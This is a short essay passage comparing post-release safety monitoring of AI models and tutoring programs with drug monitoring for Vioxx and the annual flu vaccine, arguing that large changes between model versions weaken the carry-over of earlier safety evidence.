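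Monitoring was slow to work even for Vioxx, a product that didn't change while in use. Researchers had raised concerns about its effects on the heart by 2000, four years before its withdrawal. Doctors report side effects voluntarily and miss many of them, and drug companies, like AI providers, have reasons to interpret bad news generously. AI providers have some advantages, since they can log every conversation, compare versions on millions of users within days and change a model already in use, whereas a drug company can do little about a pill someone has already taken.

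The flu vaccine may be a better comparison than Vioxx. Its makers change the strains when the virus changes, and American regulators don't require a new full-scale trial each time because the manufacturing process stays the same. Each season, researchers use similar methods to estimate how well the vaccine worked. A similar approach could work for a tutoring program if the provider limited how much it changed the program at once and schools measured the same outcomes every year. But a new AI model can differ from the last in training data, size and training method all at once, so there is much less reason to expect the old safety evidence to apply to it.
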